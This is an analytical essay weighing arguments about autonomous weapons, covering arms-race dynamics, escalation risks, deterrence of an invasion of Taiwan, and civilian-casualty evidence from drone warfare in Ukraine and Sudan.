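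Autonomy is also hard to detect. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and the difference may be a box ticked on a screen. A government can't count its rival's autonomous weapons as it once counted missiles, so it may assume the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the broader claim that an AI revolution could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken.

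This argument assumes that states build autonomous weapons mainly because their rivals do. Altmann and Sauer give some reason to doubt this, because they also describe autonomy as the continuation of a long trend towards replacing labour with machines. Soldiers are expensive whether or not a rival is building such weapons. If states mainly want to save money, they might build large arsenals without much of a race, and an agreement with a rival would remove less of their motive.

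### Less testing

Aguirre expects safety to suffer when states fear coming second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, similarly argues that competition over autonomous weapons creates pressure to cut corners on testing and oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that secrecy could make this worse, because if few people know about a programme, few can assess it, and leaders may overestimate the weapons.

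Armies also have strong reasons to test autonomous weapons. A weapon that misfires may kill the people who launched it, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the danger of very fast friendly fire encourages armed forces to keep humans involved. An arms race would therefore weaken these safeguards only if armies feared falling behind more than they feared their own weapons. They may in wartime, but the argument that they would relies heavily on analogies with the nuclear arms race and with competition to build general AI.

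This link also fits awkwardly with the assumption that autonomous weapons spare civilians, because a weapon rushed into service is less likely to be selective. A critic who grants that assumption for the sake of argument can't then count civilian deaths from poor testing. That leaves the danger that poorly tested weapons start or widen a war.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

The *threshold for force* is the political damage and loss of life that a government must accept before it uses force. That includes the deaths of its soldiers, and Altmann and Sauer, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and the signatories of the 2015 letter all expect the threshold to fall as machines replace soldiers.

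Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect this in two situations. When a strong country attacks a weak one, it loses fewer of its own people and so faces less opposition at home. Between countries of similar strength, small clashes become more tempting, and any of them could grow into a larger war. Altmann and Sauer add that cheap swarms attacking from many directions would be hard to stop, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. They worry about the combination of low casualties, low cost and swarming, and write that a weapon isn't more likely to be used just because it is cheap.

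The argument works only if governments now hold back because of their own casualties, rather than expense or fear of retaliation. Drone campaigns and war games offer some evidence on this. The argument also depends on autonomous weapons preventing casualties that remotely controlled ones don't already prevent. It is weaker on this second point than its supporters tend to admit, because a drone pilot in Nevada is already safe. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that even if autonomous weapons were banned, swarms under human control would probably have much the same effect for the United States, except where an enemy can block the signal.

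The objection has the same problem as Arkin's case, because remote control already does much to lower the threshold for conflict. Autonomy adds most against enemies who can jam radio links, and such enemies tend to be well armed. So if autonomy itself lowers the threshold, it probably does so mainly for conflicts with capable states, and those conflicts are the most likely to become large.

A sceptical commenter on Aguirre's post objected that more conflicts don't necessarily mean more harm, because the additional ones may be small, and an incident that destroys only machines may be easier to walk away from than one that kills a crew. Russell is less hopeful about wars between robots. He argues that if countries would accept the result of a bloodless contest, they could settle their quarrels by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when death and destruction become unbearable to at least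 one side, so the robots' battle might only be the beginning.

### Machines that react to machines

Altmann and Sauer imagine two countries in a severe crisis, with swarms of drones deployed close to each other. If attacked, each swarm has a split second to respond before it is destroyed. The software on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other swarm fires back. This would be *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict widens without any leader intending it.

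They compare this with accidents in commerce. In 2011, the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. High-speed trading programs played an essential role in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices on the New York Stock Exchange collapsed until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. But no authority can stop all states at once the way a stock exchange can stop all its traders.

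Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems gave several false alarms, including one from sunlight reflected off clouds and another from a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people checked the alarm and held back. They had 10 to 30 minutes to do so for most missiles and hours for bombers, but two neighbouring swarms of autonomous weapons might leave people no time to check.

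More testing might not solve the problem, because neither side can rehearse with the other's software. Aguirre adds that the two sides would have reasons to make the interaction harder to predict. A commander wants to know exactly when a weapon will fire, and a weapon that follows a few clear rules is best for that. But if the enemy learns the rules, he can exploit them. If a drone always swerves left when a missile approaches, for example, the enemy will aim to the left. To survive against other machines, the drone has to improvise, and the better it improvises, the less its own commander can predict what it will do. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, also expects designers to make weapons unpredictable on purpose to defeat an enemy's countermeasures.

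Separating how a weapon moves from when it may fire might reduce this tension. The drone could swerve at random and still never shoot unless someone had shot at it. But an enemy can exploit a fixed rule about firing too. If he knows the drone won't fire first, he can bring his own weapons as close as he likes, and if he knows it won't fire near a hospital, he can park beside one. Soldiers who obey the law have the same problem. Aguirre fears that, when speed decides the outcome, armies will see any ability to pause and calm things down as a weakness.

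An accident of this kind could cause a war only if both sides had placed such weapons near each other in a crisis and allowed them to fire without approval. Leaders would then have to treat the exchange as a reason to fight on, even though it may have destroyed only drones. Altmann and Sauer add that this wouldn't happen against an enemy who has no autonomous weapons. We would therefore learn little about accidental war between strong countries from proof that drones make it easier to attack weak ones.

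The ban Aguirre favours would leave much of this danger in place. He would start by prohibiting small weapons that kill people, and he thinks mainly defensive systems aimed at missiles or other unmanned objects probably shouldn't face a general ban.

### Swarms and nuclear weapons

A nuclear power has *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike against it. Altmann and Sauer think swarms could put this capability in doubt by attacking missile launchers, command systems and delicate parts such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. When both sides have this reason to go first, the crisis tends towards war, a condition called *crisis instability*.

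These small drones would carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive and might need a larger aircraft to bring them within range. Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming a nuclear power this way, but they argue that the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous and distrustful.

That is plausible, but a nervous government doesn't necessarily believe it is about to lose its deterrent. A country with several missile submarines at sea can lose many antennas and still destroy its enemy's cities. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether underwater drones can find and follow submarines. Altmann and Sauer note that an unarmed drone that tracks a submarine so that another weapon can sink it would be just as destabilising. But such a drone wouldn't be an autonomous weapon, because it attacks nothing, so a ban on autonomous weapons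 wouldn't remove that danger.

Most of the potential harm lies in this last step. In Aguirre's comparison, even a small rise in the chance of nuclear war would add more expected deaths than the soldiers' lives saved would offset.

### When selectivity makes things worse

Aguirre writes that the United States has already shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries, and he warns that weapons that kill fewer bystanders could reduce that reluctance further. Such weapons may also make more attacks legal, because more attacks pass the test of proportionality when the expected civilian harm is lower.

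Suppose, hypothetically, that an older weapon kills one civilian in every two strikes and a new one kills one in every ten. Civilian deaths would rise only if the army struck more than five times as often. That is a large increase, but it could happen if the strikes are also cheap and safe for the attacker. Each additional strike may also kill its target, and a count of civilian deaths leaves out targets who are fighters.

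The sceptical commenter doubted that more precise weapons have historically made people much more willing to go to war, arguing that governments fight over national interests. Aguirre replied that "it may or may not be the case", and that he was more worried about attacks that are cheap, safe for the attacker and hard to trace. The commenter answered that a victim who doesn't know whom to blame can't retaliate at once, so untraceable attacks might be less likely to escalate. The commenter is probably right that precision doesn't make governments much more willing to start wars. But it can easily affect single strikes, because a commander's decision to attack a house may depend on who else is inside.

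The other argument is that the user of a selective weapon may intend to hit civilians. The 2015 letter describes autonomous weapons as ideal for assassinations and for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". Russell imagines a swarm programmed to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60. Even if the swarm hit no one else, it would violate the duty of distinction.

Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons reduce the technical difficulty and physical danger of assassination, the assassin's risk of being caught and the moral aversion to killing. For mass killing, he emphasises cost. He supposes that small armed drones could be mass-produced for $100 each. If half failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. A single nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions for development.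 The drones would also leave buildings standing, which would make them more useful to someone who wants to take a city.

These figures are speculative, and the commenter thought them far too optimistic about the drones. In 2020, $100 drones had a range of about 100 metres. People could go indoors, and building hundreds of thousands of armed drones would take an industry that no terrorist group has. Aguirre replied that he was more worried about smaller states making or buying such weapons than about terrorists. That is a sensible answer, though it means the most frightening scenario, in which almost anyone could use such weapons, is also the least likely.

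Autonomous weapons could let a handful of people carry out a massacre that once needed an army. This danger depends on autonomy itself, unlike the lowered threshold for using force. A swarm of 100,000 remotely controlled drones would need a great many operators, some of whom might refuse to kill children. Drones that choose their own victims who fit a typed description would not need those operators.

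### Which claims evidence can test

The spread of autonomous weapons is the easiest part of the arms-race argument to check, because researchers can count the states that have them and assess how well copied weapons work. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected autonomous weapons to take a more central role in war, possibly within five to ten years, and that forecast can be tested against events. It is harder to show that rivals drive each other's purchases, but budgets and the timing of decisions can help distinguish an arms race from ordinary modernisation. Military records could also show whether armies are cutting their testing short, but they are mostly secret.

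Researchers can test the claim that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force by comparing how states behaved before and after they acquired armed drones, although states that expect to fight are more likely to buy them, which makes the comparison difficult. The claim doesn't depend on an arms race. A country that was alone in having autonomous weapons might still find it easier to attack its neighbours, so showing that the race is exaggerated does not answer Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

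Simulations can show whether opposing swarms tend to spiral out of control, but they rely on guesses about the enemy's software. Even if engineers establish that a drone can follow a submarine, they can't test how a frightened government would react to the news. Great-power wars are too rare for statistics to help much. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that arms-race dynamics are likely to intensify, but that any resulting rise in the risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Better evidence could narrow that estimate, but people would still have to decide how much extra risk of a great-power war is worth accepting to save civilians in smaller ones.

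## The case that the race is overstated or makes war less likely

People reject the arms-race objection for different reasons. Some say that states are only modernising their forces, not racing. Others say that states will compete over autonomous weapons whatever happens, so a law-abiding country that holds back merely falls behind. A more ambitious claim is that these weapons can prevent wars, because a country that can cheaply sink an invasion fleet is less likely to face one. Each claim could be true without the others, and the first two are in tension because the second assumes a race that the first denies.

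### Whether anyone is racing

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, and that its larger long-term benefits may come from civilian uses. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, calls the phrase "AI arms race" an example of "intellectual laziness". The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) shows that the complaint is still current.

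This is true of AI in general but much less true of autonomous weapons. An electric torpedo is a weapon even though electricity isn't. The signatories of the 2015 open letter encouraged this confusion by warning of "a global AI arms race", although they wanted to ban only one kind of weapon.

Scharre's argument about money is stronger. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, and Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet these last conditions. But Wallace put normal growth in military budgets at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. One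 estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre still said the competition was "clearly not an arms race", citing a count from a couple of years earlier that put the share at about 1%.

These figures show that AI wasn't driving up the American defence budget, but they show much less about autonomous weapons, because Wallace's test measures growth in the whole budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year, the budget would have grown by only 0.7%. A race in cheap weapons could stay below the threshold for years, and critics fear these weapons partly because they are cheap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz, a political scientist, says the Houthis in Yemen spent almost two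 years firing precision-guided weapons that cost about $20,000 each. At that price, $5 billion would buy 250,000 of them.

The Manhattan Project is a useful comparison. It took only 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The people behind it wrongly believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and better intelligence in 1942 could have shown them that they had less need to hurry. The Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb sooner by stealing the project's secrets, so the project helped to start a real arms race.

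Sean Welsh's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (Quillette, 2018) treats "arms race" as just a term for technological competition in weapons, and notes that most AI is civilian. Since the world spends about 2% of its GDP on defence, Welsh expects about 2% of AI to be for defence. That is a guess, because armed forces might want more or less AI than the average industry does. The technology's civilian origin also doesn't rule out a race, since it makes the weapons easier to acquire.

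Welsh is more convincing when he says that mistrust, old grievances and strategic rivalry cause arms races, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would remove none of them. But a treaty can be useful without ending a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles while they were still enemies.

Scharre prefers to call the present situation a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He doesn't think the danger is small. Germany developed poison gas before and during the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining much military advantage. He thinks AI could lead to an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions to keep up with the other until neither can control the fighting. According to TIME, he also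 worries that a lack of regulation or treaties could still lead to a dangerous arms race.

In Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre wrote that the real danger was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. His best example of rushing is the V-22 Osprey, a non-AI aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. No rival was about to field a better aircraft of this kind. So militaries sometimes skimp on testing even without a race, and although fear of an enemy could easily make them skimp more, ending the race wouldn't stop the practice.

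Scharre is probably right, at least on the evidence he had, that "arms race" is the wrong phrase, but critics can drop it without weakening their argument much. Their argument depends on governments fearing each other and acting on that fear, whether or not the result counts as an arms race.

### Whether restraint only helps rivals

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have argued that a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't work. Armed forces add autonomy to weapons a little at a time, so it is hard to say where a ban should begin. The states most likely to misuse the weapons are also the least likely to obey a ban, so they would keep an advantage that law-abiding states gave up.

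Welsh adds a military reason. If a person must approve every target, an army can't make decisions faster than that person can, and he says nobody in defence seriously expects future wars to be slower. A country that insists on human approval might therefore lose its next war. Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, also doubts treaties, because he thinks arms control seems to work only when the weapons aren't vital to national security.

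This is a good argument against a ban that only careful countries would keep, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what rivals will do. Scharre says people in Washington often claim that China will hand more decisions to machines because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its own people. He doesn't hear this from the current and former Chinese officers he talks to, who are sceptical of AI and want control from the top. He worries more that China's armed forces feel they are behind and might accept unreliable weapons to catch up. If so, how much they hurry depends partly on how far ahead the United States seems to be.

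Believing that everyone will build these weapons anyway can also make countries more likely to build them. Chinese planners can reason about a competitor that delegates more to machines just as Bob Work did. Welsh cites polling by Horowitz in which Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Welsh reasonably takes this as a sign that public opposition depends on context, but the polling also shows how two frightened publics could each increase the other's support for developing these weapons.

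Even if autonomous weapons are inevitable, governments still have to decide what to use them for. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic but specific limits are possible. He accepts autonomous weapons for some battlefield tasks but wants people to control anything that could escalate a crisis. A government can tell its sailors to defend themselves without starting a war, and they will try to work out what that means. He isn't sure that a machine would understand the consequences as they would.

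Anderson and Waxman also want limits on autonomous weapons, and would have states decide which uses to allow by developing standards under the existing laws of war. The American approval rule for weapons that select people is already such a limit, although no treaty requires it. The argument that these weapons are inevitable therefore counts against trying to abolish them, but much less against a rule that keeps them away from people or from nuclear forces.

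### Making an invasion fail

*Deterrence by denial* means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening to punish him afterwards. The most discussed case is Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking by force. China has the world's largest navy, but it would have to carry tens or even hundreds of thousands of troops across a strait about 170 km wide and land them under fire. By one estimate, its navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, whereas the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy.

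In June 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He said drones would make the Chinese forces "utterly miserable" and buy time for other forces to get into position. In the CNAS report *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) argued that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because weapons based on the island can have a short range and so cost less.

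Their plan has four layers. About 80 km from the coast, long-range aerial, surface and underwater drones would start to hit the invasion fleet and make it use up its defensive missiles. Between 40 km and 5 km out, sea mines would slow the landing craft and force them into channels, where one-way attack drones could strike them. Short-range drones would attack over the last 5 km, and again on the beaches. Taiwan would need tens of thousands of drones, along with air defences to stop Chinese aircraft from controlling the sky.

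Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin with attacks on Taiwan's satellites, digital networks and navigation signals. These attacks could cut drones off from their operators, so the plan needs some autonomy. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) recommended that the United States buy attack drones with "relatively simple autonomy" to use against ships, and that Taiwan invest in software to guide small drones over the last part of their flight.

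Only some of these would be autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator on the beach picks a landing craft and the software keeps the drone on course after the link fails, but autonomous if it flies 60 km out and looks for a ship to attack. Autonomy is easier to justify there than almost anywhere else, because most civilians would stay well away from an invasion fleet.

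But China plans to requisition civilian ships to help carry troops and supplies. A drone that attacked only warships would let these through, and one that attacked any large ship might sink a neutral freighter. According to *Why a drone war in Asia would look different*, Pettyjohn, Campbell and their colleague Hannah Dennis have suggested that America could send thousands of larger drones to hit any ship in sight. That might stop an invasion, but the targeting would be far from selective.

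Ukraine is the main reason people believe such a plan could work. It has sunk large Russian warships with uncrewed boats, and drones over the front have made it very hard to advance without heavy losses. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that cheap drones have helped a smaller, outgunned army hold off a larger one. But CNAS noted in 2024 that people still piloted most of the drones, and at the end of 2025 Scharre still described them as mostly remotely controlled. The war is therefore good evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons can help a weaker army defend itself, but rather weak evidence that autonomous ones can.

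Autonomy may do more to stop an invasion than to deter one. The evidence from Ukraine is about defence. Ukraine built most of its drone force after Russia invaded, so the war doesn't show whether having such a force beforehand would have kept Russia out. Scharre thinks an invasion of Taiwan depends on whether China's leaders believe they could get away with it, and he points out that Putin went ahead with a war that has left Russia weaker on balance. Taiwan could parade its drones, but it couldn't easily prove that their software works under jamming without helping China to defeat that software.

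China can use the same technology to attack. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) warns that Chinese forces could launch swarms from land, sea or air against ships, and that American and allied forces might face them in the Taiwan Strait. In *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations* (2023), Kallenborn expects swarms to be useful both for landing on a hostile coast and for defending one. In 2024 CNAS judged that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in a war over Taiwan. China already had a large and varied fleet, and Russia had shown that a bigger power can adapt to a smaller one's inventions and then outproduce it. In *Countering the Swarm* (2026), Pettyjohn and Campbell add that drones are likely to threaten American forces in any future conflict, which might make Washington less willing to come to Taiwan's aid.

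Taiwan still has one advantage that China can't copy, which is that it doesn't have to send people across the water. China does, because drones can sink ships but can't occupy a city. A drone with a range of 10 km can hit a landing craft off a Taiwanese beach but can't reach the Chinese mainland, so China has little reason to fear such drones unless it plans to invade. The longer-range drones that American forces would need are more threatening, since some could hit Chinese ports as well as ships. CNAS suggested storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, but said the United States would have to weigh the military benefit against the geostrategic risk.

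The argument from denial is convincing for short-range weapons on an island, but it is harder to extend to countries with long land borders or to autonomous weapons in general. Taiwan also does not yet have the force that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe. CNAS's *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026) says that Taiwan has fallen short in developing what it needs to repel an invasion, and that its manufacturers face high costs because they have to avoid Chinese parts.

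### Whether critics have shown that more people would die

Autonomous weapons might prevent some wars and encourage others. Bogosian accepts that governments may fight more readily when they lose machines instead of soldiers, but he says critics need a clear case that total casualties would rise and don't have one.

In an undergraduate paper, Bogosian worked out when robots would increase total casualties, assuming that civilians make up half of the casualties in war. Robots would do so only if governments thought the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines was worth more than a third of the total cost of a war. If a war cost a government 90 units, counting lives, money and everything else it cares about, switching to machines would have to save it more than 30 for total casualties to rise. Bogosian thinks robots could either raise or lower the total. He expects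 them to do better in wars of national security than in foreign interventions.

Critics can use the threshold to see what they would have to measure, but it comes from a simple model, and how much a government minds losing soldiers is hard to quantify. A bigger problem is that the threshold counts all casualties together. Suppose an average war kills 50 soldiers and 50 civilians. Machines then replace all the soldiers, and the number of wars rises from two to three. Total deaths fall from 200 to 150, so the machines pass Bogosian's test, but civilian deaths rise from 100 to 150. To leave civilians better off, the machines would also have to cut civilian deaths per war by more than a third.

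Bogosian, who has been a soldier, finds it "a little bit gross" to keep soldiers in danger so that politicians will hesitate. By the same logic, he says, armies should give up body armour and medics. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends the risk on principle. But armour and medics only reduce an army's losses, while machines might almost eliminate them and so could affect a government's decisions much more. Bogosian adds that a country can pay for lost machinery but not for lost soldiers, which would make a clash easier to settle if both governments wanted to end it.

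Bogosian's demand for proof makes most sense for the people he was addressing, who were deciding whether to put effort into a campaign for a ban. It is reasonable to ask campaigners to show that their campaign would do some good, but it is just as reasonable to ask a government that wants a new weapon to show that fewer people would die, and he admits he can't show that.

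## Whether more selective weapons have killed fewer civilians

Bogosian demands that critics of autonomous weapons count the dead, and the same demand applies to defenders. Arkin predicted that machines could one day spare civilians better than soldiers do, but there are too few documented attacks on people by autonomous weapons to check this directly. The closest evidence comes from drones that people steer, some of which use software to finish the attack, and from a computer system that reportedly suggested to Israeli officers whom to bomb.

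### Counting civilian deaths

Suppose an army has been shelling enemy trucks and then buys a drone that hits more often and harms fewer bystanders. Researchers could judge the drone by civilian deaths per strike, by deaths per truck destroyed or by deaths over the whole year, always in comparison with artillery. These counts can disagree, as they do in this invented example:

| One year of attacks | Artillery | Drone, same number of strikes | Drone, four times as many strikes |
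|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Trucks destroyed | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Civilian deaths | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deaths per truck destroyed | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the same number of strikes, the drone is better on every measure. But drones are cheap, so the army may well attack more often. If it strikes four times as often, total civilian deaths rise from 50 to 80, even though civilian deaths are 60% lower per strike and 90% lower per truck than with artillery.

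Whether the drone has done harm depends on what the army would have done without it. Destroying all 320 trucks with artillery would have taken 1,600 strikes and killed 800 civilians, so if the army was determined to destroy them all, switching to the drone saved 720 lives. If it would have stopped after 20 trucks, because it was short of shells or uneasy about bystanders, it killed 30 more civilians with the drone than it would have with artillery. Casualty records alone can't show which is true, because they don't include attacks that never happened.

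Another weakness of deaths per target is that the attacker usually decides who counts as a target. If an army lists more men as fighters, its record improves without any change in who dies.

### What piloted drones have done

Both armies in Ukraine rely heavily on small drones with cameras. A pilot watches live video from the drone, chooses a target, and either drops an explosive on it or crashes the drone into it. These drones are a fair test of how precision affects civilians but a poor one of autonomy, because a person picks the target and usually follows it until the strike.

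Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in the first three years and two months of the war in Ukraine, up to April 2025, according to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). In the first half of 2026 alone, they killed 418 and injured 2,437, up from 218 and 1,511 in the same period of 2025, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by about 65% between those two periods, while civilian casualties from all weapons rose by 37%.

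Short-range drones killed 42 civilians and injured 283 in Ukraine in April 2025, the worst month up to then (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*, 2025). In July 2026 they killed 111 and injured 710 (Interfax-Ukraine, *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries*, 2026). Deaths fell to 87 in September (UA.News, *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September*, 2026). The latest monthly count, for October, is 68 killed and 380 injured, together 19% of all civilian casualties that month (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026).

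These totals show that a precise weapon can kill a growing number of civilians. They don't show how many attacks the drones made, how many soldiers and vehicles they destroyed, or how many civilians artillery would have killed instead. The totals are also incomplete, because the UN monitors count only what they can verify and have no access to occupied territory. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held areas caused 89% of the casualties counted up to April 2025. For October 2026, the monitors confirmed 12 civilian deaths from all weapons in occupied territory, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90 there and another 59 in Russia. The monitors could not check most of these claims, so the real toll may be higher, and so may the share caused by Ukrainian attacks.

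Russian glide bombs, which are much heavier weapons that aircraft release at a distance from the target, also did more harm in 2026. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that they became significantly more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian jamming. Yet bombs from aircraft killed 45 civilians in June and 105 in July, and glide bombs killed 92 in October, twice as many as in September. Better accuracy wasn't enough to bring the number down, though it may have had nothing to do with the increase, since Russia may have dropped more bombs or aimed more of them at cities.

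Drone attacks in Sudan's civil war became deadlier in 2025. PBS's *Drone strikes have killed more than 1000 civilians in Sudan this year* cites figures from the conflict monitor ACLED showing that drone attacks rose by 81% that year while the deaths they caused rose by 600%. Deaths per attack therefore almost quadrupled. The dead include combatants, so part of the rise could be military success, but the UN's human rights chief says drones have killed more than 1,000 civilians in 2026.

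### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

The most detailed evidence of how pilots use these drones comes from Kherson, a city on the Dnipro river. Ukraine recaptured it in November 2022, and the Russian forces withdrew to the opposite bank. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that the Russian forces there had systematically attacked civilians with drones since July 2024 and had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder.

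The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up, interviewed 91 people from the affected areas. It examined more than 300 videos of attacks and established where 124 of them took place. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

Most of the drones were commercial models that the Russians had adapted to carry explosives. Pilots chased people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, and attacked ambulances. Many of the victims were older people who could not easily get away. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the videos posted on Telegram channels linked to the Russian units show that the pilots could see their victims were civilians. One post warned that "any movement is a target" in the "red zone", the channels' name for the area under attack.

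Precision made this kind of attack possible, because artillery can terrorise a town but can't follow a particular person down the street. In January 2025, a woman walking her dog in the settlement of Antonivka saw two drones coming towards her. She hid under a bush, and the drones dropped an explosive on either side of her. She survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds. The Future of Life Institute warns in *Myths vs. Fact* (2025) that better targeting could also serve atrocities, and the attacks in Kherson show that this can happen even with human pilots.

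Kherson is also evidence against the idea that soldiers harm civilians mainly because they are afraid. The pilots were across a river from people who posed no threat to them, and could see them clearly on a screen. Arkin could reply that he would like to replace such pilots, because software takes no pleasure in cruelty, and some of the videos had background music and looked like video games. But the commission found that the attacks followed an organisational policy, and it thought the Russian authorities wanted to force people to leave. Commanders with that aim could give an autonomous drone a target profile that matched any person or car in the red zone.

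The attacks also show how misleading deaths per strike can be. In August 2024, Kherson's governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, said that Russian forces had attacked the region with drones about 3,300 times in thirty days, killing seven people and injuring 112. That is about one death per 470 attacks, which would look remarkably good to anyone who knew nothing else. Prokudin didn't say how many of the attacks were aimed at soldiers or how many drones missed, but a campaign of murder can clearly still have very few deaths per strike.

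The commission later found the same pattern in two more provinces, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv, and the United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025) describes attacks along more than 300 km of the river. The drones had killed more than 200 civilians in the three provinces by the commission's October 2025 report, according to the Saudi Gazette (2025). In May the commission had said that the attacks might amount to forcible transfer of the population, and by October it had concluded that they did, as UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025) reported.

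Russia and Ukraine both deny targeting civilians. Russian officials have accused Ukrainian forces of similar attacks in the occupied part of Kherson Province, but Russia did not cooperate with the commission, which could not corroborate the claims. There is therefore a lot of evidence about how some Russian units used precise drones and much less about how Ukrainian pilots use the same equipment.

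### Automated terminal guidance

Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone before the drone reaches its target. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot typically marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone onto it even if the link fails. Such drones are only semi-autonomous, but they are the closest thing to autonomous attack that an army has used in large numbers.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation, which includes this last stretch of the flight, raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. A target that once took eight or nine drones might take only one or two. It also describes success as three to four times more likely, which fits only if the old rate was close to 20%. The figures are best treated as rough because they come from a study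 based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell.

If the figures are even roughly right, far fewer drones fail. At a success rate of 15%, between five and six drones fail for every one that hits. At 75%, one fails for every three that hit. That would protect civilians if many of the failed drones had been coming down among them, but CSIS gives no data on civilian harm, and a drone that crashes in an empty field hurts nobody. CSIS also describes precision as "not very high", with Ukrainian forces expecting a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be good enough for hitting a truck on an empty road, but it could endanger civilians if the truck is parked beside a bus stop.

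In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, gave guidance modules from seven companies the same test. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* ("The drone finds and destroys the target by itself", 2026).

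Passing required two hits in at most three attempts, so a module that hit only half the time would have had an even chance of passing. Only hits counted, so companies got no credit for a drone that could recognise a civilian car or would turn away if a child walked in front of the target.

RBC-Ukraine adds that the number of targets hit with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of the year. This may mostly be because more drones carry the software, rather than because a larger share of them hit their targets. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described the use of AI in new drones as limited. But according to Trench Art, a website that covers the war, AI targeting spread to short-range drones on a large scale from 2025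 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

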